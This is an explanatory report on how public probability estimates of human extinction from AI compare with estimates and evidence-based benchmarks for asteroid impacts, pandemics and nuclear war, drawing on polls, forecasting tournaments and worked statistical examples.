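# Public estimates of catastrophe: AI extinction compared with nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids

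## What would make a public estimate of catastrophe too high?

Researchers who study public attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) often ask people how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. Some offer a choice of words, such as "unlikely", and others ask for a percentage. A percentage from someone without special training in the hazard or in forecasting is a lay estimate. Researchers have also collected lay estimates for older fears, including nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts. There is decent evidence about the true odds of some of these, which helps in interpreting the answers about AI.

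Suppose that in a poll, the public gives AI a 5% chance of ending humanity this century. The same people might also give 5% to an asteroid, or to anything else frightening that an interviewer mentioned, in which case the number would have very little to do with AI. We cannot tell whether this is so from a poll that asks only about AI.

### Two explanations for a high number

A public estimate can be checked against a benchmark, which may be a measured rate, a historical frequency or a specialist forecast. The general-inflation hypothesis is that people give similar, high estimates for any catastrophe, even when the benchmarks differ enormously. The rival hypothesis is that people's estimates for AI are high relative to their own estimates for other hazards.

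Three imaginary respondents show what each hypothesis predicts. The benchmarks in the table are also made up, just for the arithmetic. The number in brackets is the level error, which is the estimate divided by its benchmark.

| | Asteroid | Pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Ann | 5% (5,000 times) | 5% (500 times) | 5% (50 times) |
| Ben | 0.1% (100 times) | 1% (100 times) | 10% (100 times) |
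| Cara | 0.01% (10 times) | 0.1% (10 times) | 20% (200 times) |

Ann's estimates show only general inflation. Discrimination here means how far a person's estimates differ between hazards whose benchmarks differ, and Ann has none. Ben is wrong by a factor of 100 every time, but he discriminates perfectly because his estimates rise in proportion to the benchmarks. Cara exaggerates every risk a little and AI risk a lot, so AI stands out in her estimates.

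Ann gave the same number for every risk, so her level error is smallest for AI only because AI has the highest benchmark in the table. Her level errors alone don't show that she judges AI more sensibly than asteroids. Ben's AI figure is a hundred times his asteroid figure, yet he is no more wrong about AI than about asteroids. A high AI figure relative to the others is therefore not necessarily an overestimate. Whether it is depends on the benchmark for AI, which is the least reliable in the table.

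Real people are probably mixtures of Ann, Ben and Cara. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports on a 2022 tournament for specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the report, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapon use. This suggests that part of an AI estimate reflects the person's general outlook rather than their view of AI, even among people who had months to think about it. But it doesn't establish general inflation, and the participants were not the general public. Someone could be gloomy about every risk for good reasons, such as a considered view that civilisation is fragile, and still be gloomiest about AI.

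### Extinction and global catastrophe

We need to define an event before we can judge whether an estimate of its probability is too high. Extinction is the end of humanity, though the 2022 tournament defined it as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The most useful definition of a global catastrophe here is an event that kills more than 10% of living humans within five years. Almost any sudden extinction would also be a global catastrophe, but most global catastrophes would leave billions of survivors. The probability of extinction from a sudden event therefore cannot exceed the probability of catastrophe from it, and may be far lower.

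How much less likely extinction is than catastrophe depends on the hazard. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out in *Extinction of the human species* that an extinction-level event would have to eliminate virtually all humans in every environment they inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. He considers it very unlikely that a natural pandemic would be the primary cause of extinction, and unlikely that a nuclear war would cause it directly. Either could still kill an unprecedented number of people. A public estimate of extinction by nuclear war might therefore look reasonable when compared with a specialist forecast of nuclear catastrophe, but absurdly high when compared with a forecast of nuclear extinction.

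Definitions of catastrophe also vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one that starts at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that starts at the deaths of 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, which is an eighty-fold difference in the death toll. US legislation, as the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) quotes it, defines a global catastrophic risk without a number, as a risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, argues that the probability of a catastrophe depends on the severity in question, so an analyst has to state both.

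An estimate of AI extinction can also be too high if the survey question covers other outcomes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey with a question adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The original question asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Somebody who expects machines to run the world while humans live on comfortably but without power might well give that a high probability. Their answer would not be comparable to the odds of an asteroid killing everyone.

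The period matters as well. From the long survival of the genus *Homo*, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated that natural hazards carry less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of extinction per year, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh. Over a century that comes to less than about 1 in 8,700. The risk is the same in both cases, but a careless comparison of an annual rate with a lay estimate "by 2100" would add a factor of nearly a hundred to the apparent error. (Baum has cautioned that the estimate leaves out the fragility of modern civilisation, so it may be too reassuring.)

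### Where the benchmarks come from

The best benchmark is the estimate for asteroids, which Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can model how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, and extrapolate to impacts too large and rare to have been observed. They also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and make agriculture collapse. Through sky surveys, astronomers have identified the trajectories of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, which puts the chance of one hitting Earth in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000.

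*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that with as much data as we have on asteroids, including observations of nothing happening, the evidence can outweigh a person's initial guess. An optimist and a pessimist who follow it will reach the same estimate. The effects of an impact are less certain. Some scholars think that pockets of humanity would survive even a ten-kilometre asteroid like the one that probably killed the dinosaurs, and Baum has proposed 100 metres as the size at which to start worrying about global effects. But a person who puts the chance of extinction by asteroid this century at 5% is wrong, in much the same way as a person who misstates the odds of a lottery.

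The historical record of pandemics is good for moderate events and poor for the worst ones. The 1918 influenza killed somewhere between 1% and 5% of the world's population, short of the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. To estimate the probability of worse pandemics, researchers have to assume a shape for the distribution of death tolls. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) mentions one author who assumed an exponential distribution for influenza deaths, and others who assumed a power law for deaths from biological attacks. The choice greatly affects the estimated probability of the largest death tolls. In an exponential distribution, the probability falls by the same factor with each extra million deaths, while in a power law it falls by the same factor only with each doubling of the death toll, so very large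 events stay much more likely.

The record also comes from a time with less air travel and fewer megacities, and it contains almost no evidence about engineered diseases. Beard and colleagues describe two attempts to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of a biosecurity failure, yet their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. A gap that large is a reason to be careful about dismissing the public's numbers. A lay estimate for "a pandemic" therefore needs two benchmarks, a reasonably solid one for natural outbreaks and a very loose one for artificial ones.

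There is even less history to count for nuclear war. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war with each other, but a few decades without one is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If the annual probability were 1%, the chance of getting through eighty years without a war would still be about 45%. Researchers have tried to learn more from the record by studying near misses and by breaking the path to war into steps. Martin Hellman, for example, multiplied the probabilities of four events leading from a crisis like the Cuban one of 1962 to nuclear war. Others have polled experts or built fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system might fail. All these methods require judgment. Beard and colleagues note that Hellman openly chose his evidence so as not to seem "alarmist".

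The death toll from a nuclear war is also uncertain. One team of climate modellers estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could kill over 5 billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocks the sunlight. Another team modelling a nuclear exchange expects less soot and milder effects. The benchmark for nuclear catastrophe is therefore mostly specialist judgment, informed by some history and physics.

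There isn't even that much agreement about AI. Beard and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that every source on the threat from AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is unavoidable for now. People have proposed various reference classes (sets of comparable past events), including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none has much bearing on whether humans will build superintelligent machines and lose control of them. There is also no physical theory to extrapolate from.

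Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses a die to show how a single percentage can hide uncertainty. If you have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank, you might estimate a 1 in 3 chance of rolling a star. But only one face definitely has a star, so the evidence firmly supports just 1 in 6, while up to 4 in 6 remains plausible. Lohn thinks most of the uncertainty about AI is like not knowing what is on the unseen faces. Experts also disagree widely. He cites a study in which a sceptical group and a concerned group gave estimates of 0.1% and 25%. A hypothetical public estimate of 5% would be 50 times too high by the first benchmark and five times too low by the second.

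Track records are of limited help in judging whether an estimate is too high. A superforecaster's record on elections and wars is real evidence of skill, but it can't rule out a habit of inflating tiny probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports the truth, while the other never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. To be 95% sure that the truthful forecaster scores better, you would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score, another standard way of grading predictions.

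Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that specialists inflate the risk from AI, partly because people who worry about it are drawn to the field. The suspicion is reasonable, but their argument about track records also makes it very hard to prove. A reader's comment under their essay makes a similar complaint, that uncertainty could mean the risk is higher as well as lower. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the burden of proof on those who want governments to restrict AI. That may be a fair rule for policy, but it doesn't help us decide whether 5% is too high. We can call an estimate of the asteroid risk too high because the evidence has more or less fixed the number, but for now we can only say that an estimate of the AI risk is higher than the one given by some particular group of specialists.

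### Median and mean

A claim such as "the public gives AI a 5% chance" may report a mean or a median, and the two can differ widely. Suppose ten people answer 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 50 and 50 percent. The median, the midpoint of the ranked answers, is 1.5%. The mean is 12%, which is higher than eight of the ten answers. Without the two answers of 50, the mean would drop to 2.5% and the median to 1%. Some people answer 50% to mean "I don't know". *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and De Bruin, 1999) linked a suspicious "blip" at 50 in surveys about unlikely events to open-ended probability scales.

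The median is the better guide to what a typical person thinks, but it discards information. Somebody who says 50% may sincerely mean it, and a public in which a fifth of people expect catastrophe is different from one in which nobody does. Comparing the public's mean with the specialists' median would be plainly unfair. In the example above, that alone would make the public look eight times more worried than specialists who had given the same ten answers.

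Multiplying the medians of experts' separate estimates can also give a different result from the median of their overall estimates, a problem Beard and colleagues raise in connection with AI. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligent AI at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 90%, 10% and 50% respectively. Both medians are 50%, which multiply to 25%. But the experts' own overall estimates are 9%, 5% and 45%, with a median of 9%. A benchmark based on the separate medians would therefore be nearly three times as high as one based on asking the experts directly for the overall chance.

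## How do public estimates compare with the record for asteroids and pandemics?

An asteroid or comet as big as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, so the chance of one hitting in any given century is about one in a million, or 0.0001%. That figure is a good benchmark for the public's estimates of extinction by asteroid, but there is no benchmark nearly as firm for extinction by pandemic.

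Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, give this rate for dinosaur-scale impacts. Morrison worked at NASA, Chapman was a planetary scientist, and Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk. They base their impact rates mostly on craters that have built up over about three billion years on the Moon's dark plains. Astronomers can also estimate the rate, less precisely, from the asteroids and comets they see today. Morrison and colleagues thought scientists knew the average rate to within a factor of two, from small objects up to the very largest.

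The chance of extinction could be lower than the chance of a dinosaur-scale impact, because some people might survive, and because astronomers already knew in 1993 that no asteroid on an Earth-crossing orbit was big enough to cause a disaster on that scale. Only a large comet could still do it. The chance of extinction could also be higher, because asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres across hit more often, and ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the philosopher Toby Ord could not rule out extinction from those either. Ord's estimate for asteroids is also about one in a million, according to 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*. Even if that is ten times too low, an answer of 5% is 5,000 times too high.

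### Smaller impacts and sky surveys

Most asteroids that reach the Earth are far too small to threaten humanity. The table shows how quickly the odds fall as the impacts get bigger. The intervals are from Morrison and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Impact | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion with the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, usually high in the atmosphere | About a year | Almost certain |
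| Explosion like the one that flattened a Siberian forest in 1908 | A few centuries | Roughly 20% to 40% |
| Impact that kills more than a quarter of humanity | About 500,000 years | 0.02% |
| Dinosaur-scale impact | About 100 million years | 0.0001% |

The third row is the least certain, because it depends on how people would cope as well as on how often asteroids hit. An object 1.5 to 2 kilometres across would throw up enough dust to ruin harvests around the world, and few countries store a year's worth of food. Morrison and colleagues thought the true interval between such impacts could be anything from 100,000 years to several million, and that an impact would probably destabilise civilisation without threatening the survival of the species.

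Sky surveys have since lowered the estimated odds. In 1993 astronomers had found fewer than 10% of the near-Earth asteroids a kilometre across, and now they have found 95% of those above that size. Once they have worked out that an asteroid will miss Earth, it no longer contributes to the estimated risk. Removing 95% of a risk of 0.02% per century, or 1 in 5,000, leaves 1 in 100,000, which is close to the current estimate of 1 in 120,000 for an asteroid of more than a kilometre. The agreement is partly luck, since the two figures are for slightly different sizes.

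Comets are harder to rule out because they can arrive from the outer solar system with a year's warning or less. Morrison and colleagues attributed roughly a quarter of the total impact risk of 1 in 5,000 to them, or about 1 in 20,000. On these old figures, comets are now a bigger danger than the remaining asteroids, but the two together still come to less than 0.01% per century.

### What people say about asteroids

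Every autumn the polling company Ipsos asks people in a few dozen countries what they expect to happen in the following year. One of the statements they judge likely or unlikely is "An asteroid will hit the Earth" (Ipsos, 2022). According to Ipsos' *Global predictions for 2023*, 22% of about 24,500 adults in 36 countries thought this was likely in 2023, up from 16% the year before and 15% the year before that. The figure was 22% again for 2024, with 56% calling an impact unlikely and the rest giving neither answer (Ipsos, *Global Advisor Predictions 2024*, 2023).

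These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities. If everyone who said "likely" meant more than 50% and everyone else meant zero, the average probability would be at least 11%, which is a rough lower limit. The chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre across hits in a particular year is about 1 in 12 million. If people had that event in mind, their average estimate was more than a million times too high.

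An error that large suggests that many people were answering a different question. The statement didn't specify the asteroid's size, and small asteroids explode in the atmosphere all the time, so someone who took it literally or remembered news footage of a meteor could reasonably have answered "likely". But this can't be the whole explanation, because 18% of people in the same poll thought that aliens would visit the Earth in 2023, which isn't likely even on a literal reading. Some people may have been joking or clicking carelessly, and others may agree with most things a pollster suggests. We can't subtract the 18% from the 22%, since they may not be the same people, but it would be unwise to treat the whole 22% as a considered opinion about asteroids.

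The asteroid figure rose from 16% to 22% although the real risk hadn't changed. Ipsos attributed the rise to a "general mood of anxiety" in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine. In the same poll, the share who expected somebody to use nuclear weapons rose from 34% to 48%, and the share who expected aliens rose from 14% to 18%. If a war can make people more worried about asteroids, their answers about asteroids depend partly on how they feel about the world, as the general-inflation hypothesis predicts.

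There are other possible explanations. NASA had deliberately crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid a few weeks before the interviews, which put asteroids in the news. The list of countries also changed a little from year to year. Anxiety may have raised some of the answers, but it didn't raise all of them, since the share who expected a rogue AI program to cause havoc fell by 15 percentage points.

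Results vary widely between countries. The world security section of the poll for 2024 covered five possible events: a new virus causing a pandemic, Donald Trump being re-elected, a rogue AI program causing havoc, the war in Ukraine ending, and an asteroid hitting Earth. In India, between 46% and 55% of respondents answered "likely" to each. In Portugal, the share ranged from 13% for the asteroid to 59% for the pandemic.

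| | Asteroid will hit in 2024 | New pandemic in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| India | 46% | 52% |
| Malaysia | 42% | 68% |
| United States | 18% | 44% |
| Great Britain | 15% | 40% |
| Portugal | 13% | 59% |
| Japan | 10% | 32% |
| Average of 34 countries | 22% | 48% |

As a group, the Indian respondents look a lot like Ann, the imaginary respondent who gave the same number for every risk, though individuals may not have answered that way. The totals would look much the same if a random half of them had ticked "likely" for each statement, or if they had a habit of agreeing with statements. Pessimism doesn't explain the pattern, because about as many people expected the end of a war, which is good news. A worldwide average that includes such answers will overstate how many people really expect an asteroid. The figures for Portugal (13%) and Japan (10%) are probably a better guide, though even those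 are high.

Slovic and a colleague carried out a more careful study in the early 1990s, which Morrison and colleagues summarise. The participants were 200 University of Oregon students with a median age of 20, and only about a quarter had heard of the danger from asteroids before the study. Each student read a seven-page briefing of media articles, rated 24 hazards on 11 scales, and then agreed or disagreed with statements about impacts. Only 6% believed a catastrophic impact would happen within 50 years, while 35% thought the next one was more than 1,000 years away.

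The benchmark for the next 50 years was about 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. If the 6% all meant a probability above 50%, the average for the whole group was at least 3%, or 300 times the benchmark. The typical student correctly did not expect a catastrophic impact in that period.

The students ranked asteroids 14th out of 24 for risk to the American public, above floods and air travel but below earthquakes and hurricanes. Morrison and colleagues calculated that the average American was more likely to die from an impact than from an earthquake, a flood or a severe storm, so by that measure the students ranked asteroids too low. No one on record has been killed by an asteroid, but two impacts in a million years that each killed 1.5 billion people would average 3,000 deaths a year, even though almost every year would have none. The students may not have been thinking about average deaths, and the calculation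 is out of date now that astronomers have found most of the large asteroids.

Some of the students also underestimated the risk because they misunderstood averages. They read that scientists expect a civilisation-threatening impact every 300,000 to 1,000,000 years, and 38% agreed that this meant no such asteroid would appear for thousands of years. But the chance is the same every year, including this one. Morrison and colleagues were forgiving, since some of their fellow scientists had made the same mistake.

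Neither survey asked for a percentage, so we can't use them to measure how far the public overestimates or underestimates the chance of extinction by asteroid. They do show that people don't always err in the same direction. Most of the students, who had just read about the subject, thought a catastrophic impact was unlikely, and some thought it less likely than it is. The Ipsos respondents gave much stranger answers. They had read no briefing, weren't told the asteroid's size, and were asked about many other predictions in the same survey.

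### The asteroid with a 3.1% chance

At the end of January 2025, astronomers estimated that the asteroid 2024 YR4 had about a 1% chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. None of the other 37,000 or so known near-Earth asteroids had a chance above 1 in 1,000 (Howells, *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?*, 2025). According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), the estimate reached 3.1% on 18 February, the highest the agency had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day and to 0.001% by 25 February.

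It is normal for the estimated chance of an impact to triple and then collapse, and it doesn't mean the experts were incompetent. The asteroid's path stays the same, but new observations give astronomers a better idea of where that path is. At first, they can only say that the asteroid will pass somewhere along a line that might be a hundred times as long as the Earth is wide. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. New observations might shorten the line to thirty Earth-widths, and if the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. When the line shrinks enough that the Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls to almost nothing.

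A poll on whether an asteroid will hit the Earth can't stand in for a poll on extinction. On 18 February, 3% was the correct figure for the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth, but as an estimate of the chance that an asteroid will end humanity this century, it would have been about 30,000 times too high. Scientific American compared the possible effects of 2024 YR4 with those of a hydrogen bomb, which could destroy a city but not the rest of the world. The two questions sound alike, and someone following the news that month could easily have answered the question about extinction with the figure for an impact.

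### How often pandemics happen

Pandemics are far more common than dangerous asteroid impacts. New strains of influenza caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and a new coronavirus caused the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. That is about one every twenty years, so the chance of a new one starting in any given year is roughly 5%. The count is somewhat arbitrary because it leaves out HIV, which spread too slowly to have an obvious starting year, and begins with a pandemic year, which slightly raises the rate. But no reasonable count would give a figure near 50%.

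Severe pandemics are rarer, but it is hard to say by how much. The 1918 influenza killed between 17 million and 100 million people, depending on the estimate, and no pandemic since has killed as large a share of the world's population. One event in a century tells us little about the rate, because it is statistically compatible with an average interval of anywhere from about 20 to about 4,000 years. Older history helps a little. The fourteenth-century Black Death may well have killed more than 10% of the world's population, which would make it a global catastrophe, but people at the time had no antibiotics and didn't know what caused the disease.

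Ipsos has also asked people whether they expect a new pandemic caused by a new virus in the coming year. Almost half expected one in 2021, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does 2021 hold?* (2021), which is understandable given that the interviews took place during COVID-19. More surprisingly, the figure hardly changed after the emergency ended. It was 48% for 2024, and 47% for 2025 in Ipsos' *Positivity about how this year has gone highest since before the pandemic*. No new pandemic began in any of those three years.

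If we again assume that "likely" meant more than 50% and that everyone else meant zero, the average probability for 2024 was at least 24%, or about five times the benchmark. The public's error about pandemics is therefore small compared with its error about asteroids, on any reading in which the asteroid does serious damage. People were right to consider a pandemic more likely, and more of them expected one than expected an asteroid in all six countries in the table above, including India. But they underestimated the difference. About twice as many people expected a pandemic as an asteroid, whereas the real chance of a pandemic in a given year is roughly 600,000 times that of an impact by an asteroid more than a kilometre across.

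That comparison is a bit unfair to the public, because people can't express a ratio of 600,000 by answering "likely" or "unlikely". A person who thinks a pandemic has a 5% chance and an asteroid has almost none should call both unlikely. The shares show only that people see a difference, not how big they think it is.

### Was it a mistake to expect a pandemic?

It may seem unreasonable to say that people exaggerate the risk of pandemics when there has just been one. Specialists had warned about a pandemic for years, and anyone who said in 2019 that one was coming was right, though many people found the idea far-fetched.

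The objection is a good one if the question is whether another pandemic will ever happen. At 5% a year, the chance of at least one new pandemic is about 40% over ten years and more than 99% over a century, so someone who considers another pandemic practically certain in their grandchildren's lifetime isn't overestimating the risk.

The 2020 pandemic is much weaker as a defence of people who expect a new one next year. If one forecaster gives a new pandemic a 50% chance every year and another gives it 5%, the 2020 pandemic favours the first by a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1. But no new pandemic began in the five years from 2021 to 2025, and each of those years had a probability of 50% according to the first forecaster and 95% according to the second. The whole record from 2020 to 2025 therefore favours the second forecaster by about 2.5 to 1. The 2020 starting date was chosen to suit the first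 forecaster, as the ten years before it had no new pandemic either.

People who answer a poll may not pay much attention to the date, though. Somebody who hears "Will there be a new pandemic in 2024?" might well answer the more natural question of whether there will be another one soon. If so, the 48% is not much of an error, and it makes more sense that the figure stays steady from year to year. This explanation doesn't work for large asteroids, since the chance of a catastrophic impact is tiny even over a whole lifetime.

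### From a pandemic to extinction

The public's main mistake about pandemics might be in judging how bad one could be. COVID-19 killed roughly 15 to 30 million people in its first few years, counting all excess deaths, which is well under half a percent of the world's population. A pandemic would have to be around thirty to fifty times as deadly to kill 800 million people, the threshold for a global catastrophe, and even that would leave more than seven billion alive.

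ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic to cause extinction by itself, although one could contribute alongside other disasters. Disease played some part in only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. The worst human example he gives is the arrival of European diseases in the Americas, which by one estimate killed 90% of the indigenous population. This shows that disease can do far more damage than influenza did in 1918, but some people survived even though the population had no previous exposure to a series of new diseases.

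Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from a natural pandemic at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, in a table reproduced in Gaskell's *Existential Risks*. His category includes a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, so the chance of extinction alone should be no higher. The figure is a judgment, but it is consistent with our ancestors' long survival through many epidemics without effective medicine.

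Suppose a member of the public says there is a 5% chance of a pandemic wiping out humanity this century. That is 500 times Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000. At the historical rate, we should expect about five pandemics in the next hundred years. Each would need about a 1% chance of killing everyone to produce the 5% estimate, but only about a 1 in 50,000 chance to produce Ord's. People who hold these two estimates can therefore agree about how often pandemics happen and disagree only about how likely each one is to cause extinction, which the experience of COVID-19 doesn't settle. If anything, five pandemics in a century that each left at least 95% of humanity alive should make people slightly less inclined to expect extinction from the next one.

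The calculation changes if the person was thinking of an engineered disease. Natural selection doesn't favor a virus that spreads silently for months and then kills everyone infected, but someone might try to make one. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a "stealth" scenario in which an agent with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before anyone notices. He also mentions Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to kill everyone except its own members and tried to turn anthrax into a weapon. Such groups are rare, but advances in biology are making the necessary skills and equipment easier to get.

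Specialists disagree widely about how much this matters. Two researchers whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites call the likelihood of extinction from an engineered disease "extremely low", while Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at 1 in 30 this century. If Ord is right, a lay estimate of 5% is only 1.5 times the true risk. The same estimate can therefore be nearly right or off by a factor of 500, depending on whether the respondent imagined an engineered or a natural virus.

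Some evidence suggests that people mostly imagine natural pandemics. In June 2022, Gaskell asked 150 people online to rank eleven threats to civilisation by how much they worried about them. Natural pandemics came third and engineered ones fifth, whereas Ord considers engineered pandemics about 300 times as likely to end in existential catastrophe. The sample was small and young, and worry isn't the same as probability. But these people had just lived through COVID-19, so it would make sense for them to worry most about a worse version of it.

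## Does the public overestimate the chance of nuclear war?

The public's estimates of the chance of nuclear war are much closer to specialists' estimates than its answers about asteroids are to the scientific record. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked nuclear experts, superforecasters and members of the US public how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The public's median answer was 10%, twice the experts' 5% and ten times the superforecasters' 1%.

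The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study with the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk. The experts had at least five years' experience relevant to nuclear weapons policy, or two years and a graduate degree in the subject. A typical expert spent about seven and a half hours on the two surveys, and a typical superforecaster about 13. Members of the public took a shortened version and were paid $20 per survey.

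| Group | People | Median | Middle half of answers | Standard deviation | Median as a yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 18.4 points | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 5.3 points | 0.05% |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% | 24.9 points | 0.5% |

The last column converts each median into a constant yearly risk over about 21 years. The public's median of 10% implies a risk of roughly 0.5% a year, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 21 years at that rate is 0.995 to the power of 21, or about 90%.

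The groups' answers overlap so much that nobody could have identified a layperson in this study from an answer of 10%. A quarter of the public, about a hundred people, answered 1% or less, which is at or below the superforecasters' median. A quarter of the experts answered 18.5% or more, well above the typical answer from the public.

The 401 people weren't a representative sample of Americans, though. The institute had recruited them through Facebook ads aimed at people interested in global news, geopolitics and other topics. They had taken part in its earlier studies, so they may have been more used to giving percentages than most people. Following the news may also have made them more worried or less.

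A small level error also doesn't prove that people judge nuclear war carefully. Ann gives every catastrophe the same number, and her estimate for nuclear war would look fairly sensible too.

### Which specialists to believe

The experts' and superforecasters' estimates differ by a factor of five, which is more than the gap between the public and the experts. Participants with low forecasts pointed out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, that most leaders want to avoid catastrophe, and that killing 10 million people would take an extensive attack on major cities. Those with high forecasts worried about conflicts involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control.

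The superforecasters' 1% is hard to reconcile with an earlier forecast. In the 2022 tournament, 88 superforecasters gave a median probability of 1.8% that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10% of humanity by 2050. That is around 800 million people, eighty times the death toll in the later study. The earlier forecast covered a few more years, but such a large death toll should still have been much less likely. The two groups weren't identical, and the first made its forecasts in the months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Still, it would be unwise to treat 1% as accurate to within a factor of two or three.

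Other skilled forecasters have given higher figures. The forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a report on nuclear risk in 2022, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35% and thought the yearly risk had been similar during the Cold War. Their figure is about seven times the superforecasters' yearly figure in the 2024 study and not far below the public's.

Forecasters can disagree enormously on narrow questions. In a March 2022 exercise described by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

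Williams and colleagues tested their participants without waiting until 2045 by asking them to predict the median expert's answer. The third of experts who did worst gave a median forecast of 25% for nuclear catastrophe, against 0.5% for the middle third and 2% for the best. But people tend to assume that others agree with them, so anyone with an unusually high forecast was likely to do badly on this test, whether or not the forecast was right. Doing badly is therefore a poor reason to discard the worst third's forecasts, and discarding them would make the public look more alarmist by comparison. When participants predicted what experts would say about events before 2030, such as Iran acquiring nuclear weapons, the experts who did better generally gave higher forecasts of catastrophe.

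None of these figures is a benchmark for extinction, which is far less likely. In the 2008 Global Catastrophic Risks Survey, experts gave nuclear wars a 30% chance of killing at least a million people by 2100, 10% of killing at least a billion, and 1% of causing extinction. A lay estimate of 5% for extinction by nuclear war this century would be five times the experts' figure. It would be 50 times Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over about the same period.

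In YouGov's *World Wars* (2025), a poll of 1,152 Americans, 25% thought another world war in the next five to ten years would kill most people in the world, while 33% thought it would kill more people than the Second World War but leave most alive. The first answer, though pessimistic, matches the climate model in which a nuclear war between the United States and Russia kills over 5 billion people.

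### Experts and non-experts in 1997

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting and worked on the 2024 study, asked experts and non-experts a similar question in 1997. According to Williams and colleagues, 11 nuclear experts gave a median probability of 29% that somebody would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047. The median among 23 non-experts, who followed current affairs but had no specialised training, was 30%. Both are equivalent to about 0.7% a year.

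The laypeople were therefore no more alarmed than the experts, but the samples were too small to show that the two groups agreed in general. The median of 11 answers is the sixth-highest, and a few different recruits could have changed it a lot. The question also counted much smaller events than the 2024 study did, including a single attack on a military or civilian target, so the fall from 29% to 5% among experts doesn't mean that they had become more optimistic.

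Nobody can score these forecasts until 2047. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored other predictions from the same project. Those predictions, about changes in national borders and which countries would have nuclear weapons, could all be checked by 2022. Skill at such questions would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show who is right about nuclear war.

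Experts have also given high estimates. In 2005, Senator Richard Lugar's survey of 79 specialists in non-proliferation and national security found a median estimate of 20% for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or about 2.2% a year. No attack occurred in that period. This doesn't discredit a 20% estimate, but if the absence of an attack counts against the public's predictions, it must also count against the specialists'.

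### Polls since the Cold War

Most polls have asked only whether a nuclear war is likely, so they measure how many people think so, not what probability people assign to it. In two local surveys from around 1983 that did give probabilities, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. If they expected to live another forty years, those estimates work out to about 1% and 1.7% a year.

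Fear of an imminent nuclear war peaked in 1982, according to a master's thesis by Powell. It was already falling in late 1983, when the television film *The Day After* showed Americans the aftermath of a nuclear attack and scientists publicised the idea of nuclear winter, so heavy media coverage of a catastrophe doesn't always make people think it is closer.

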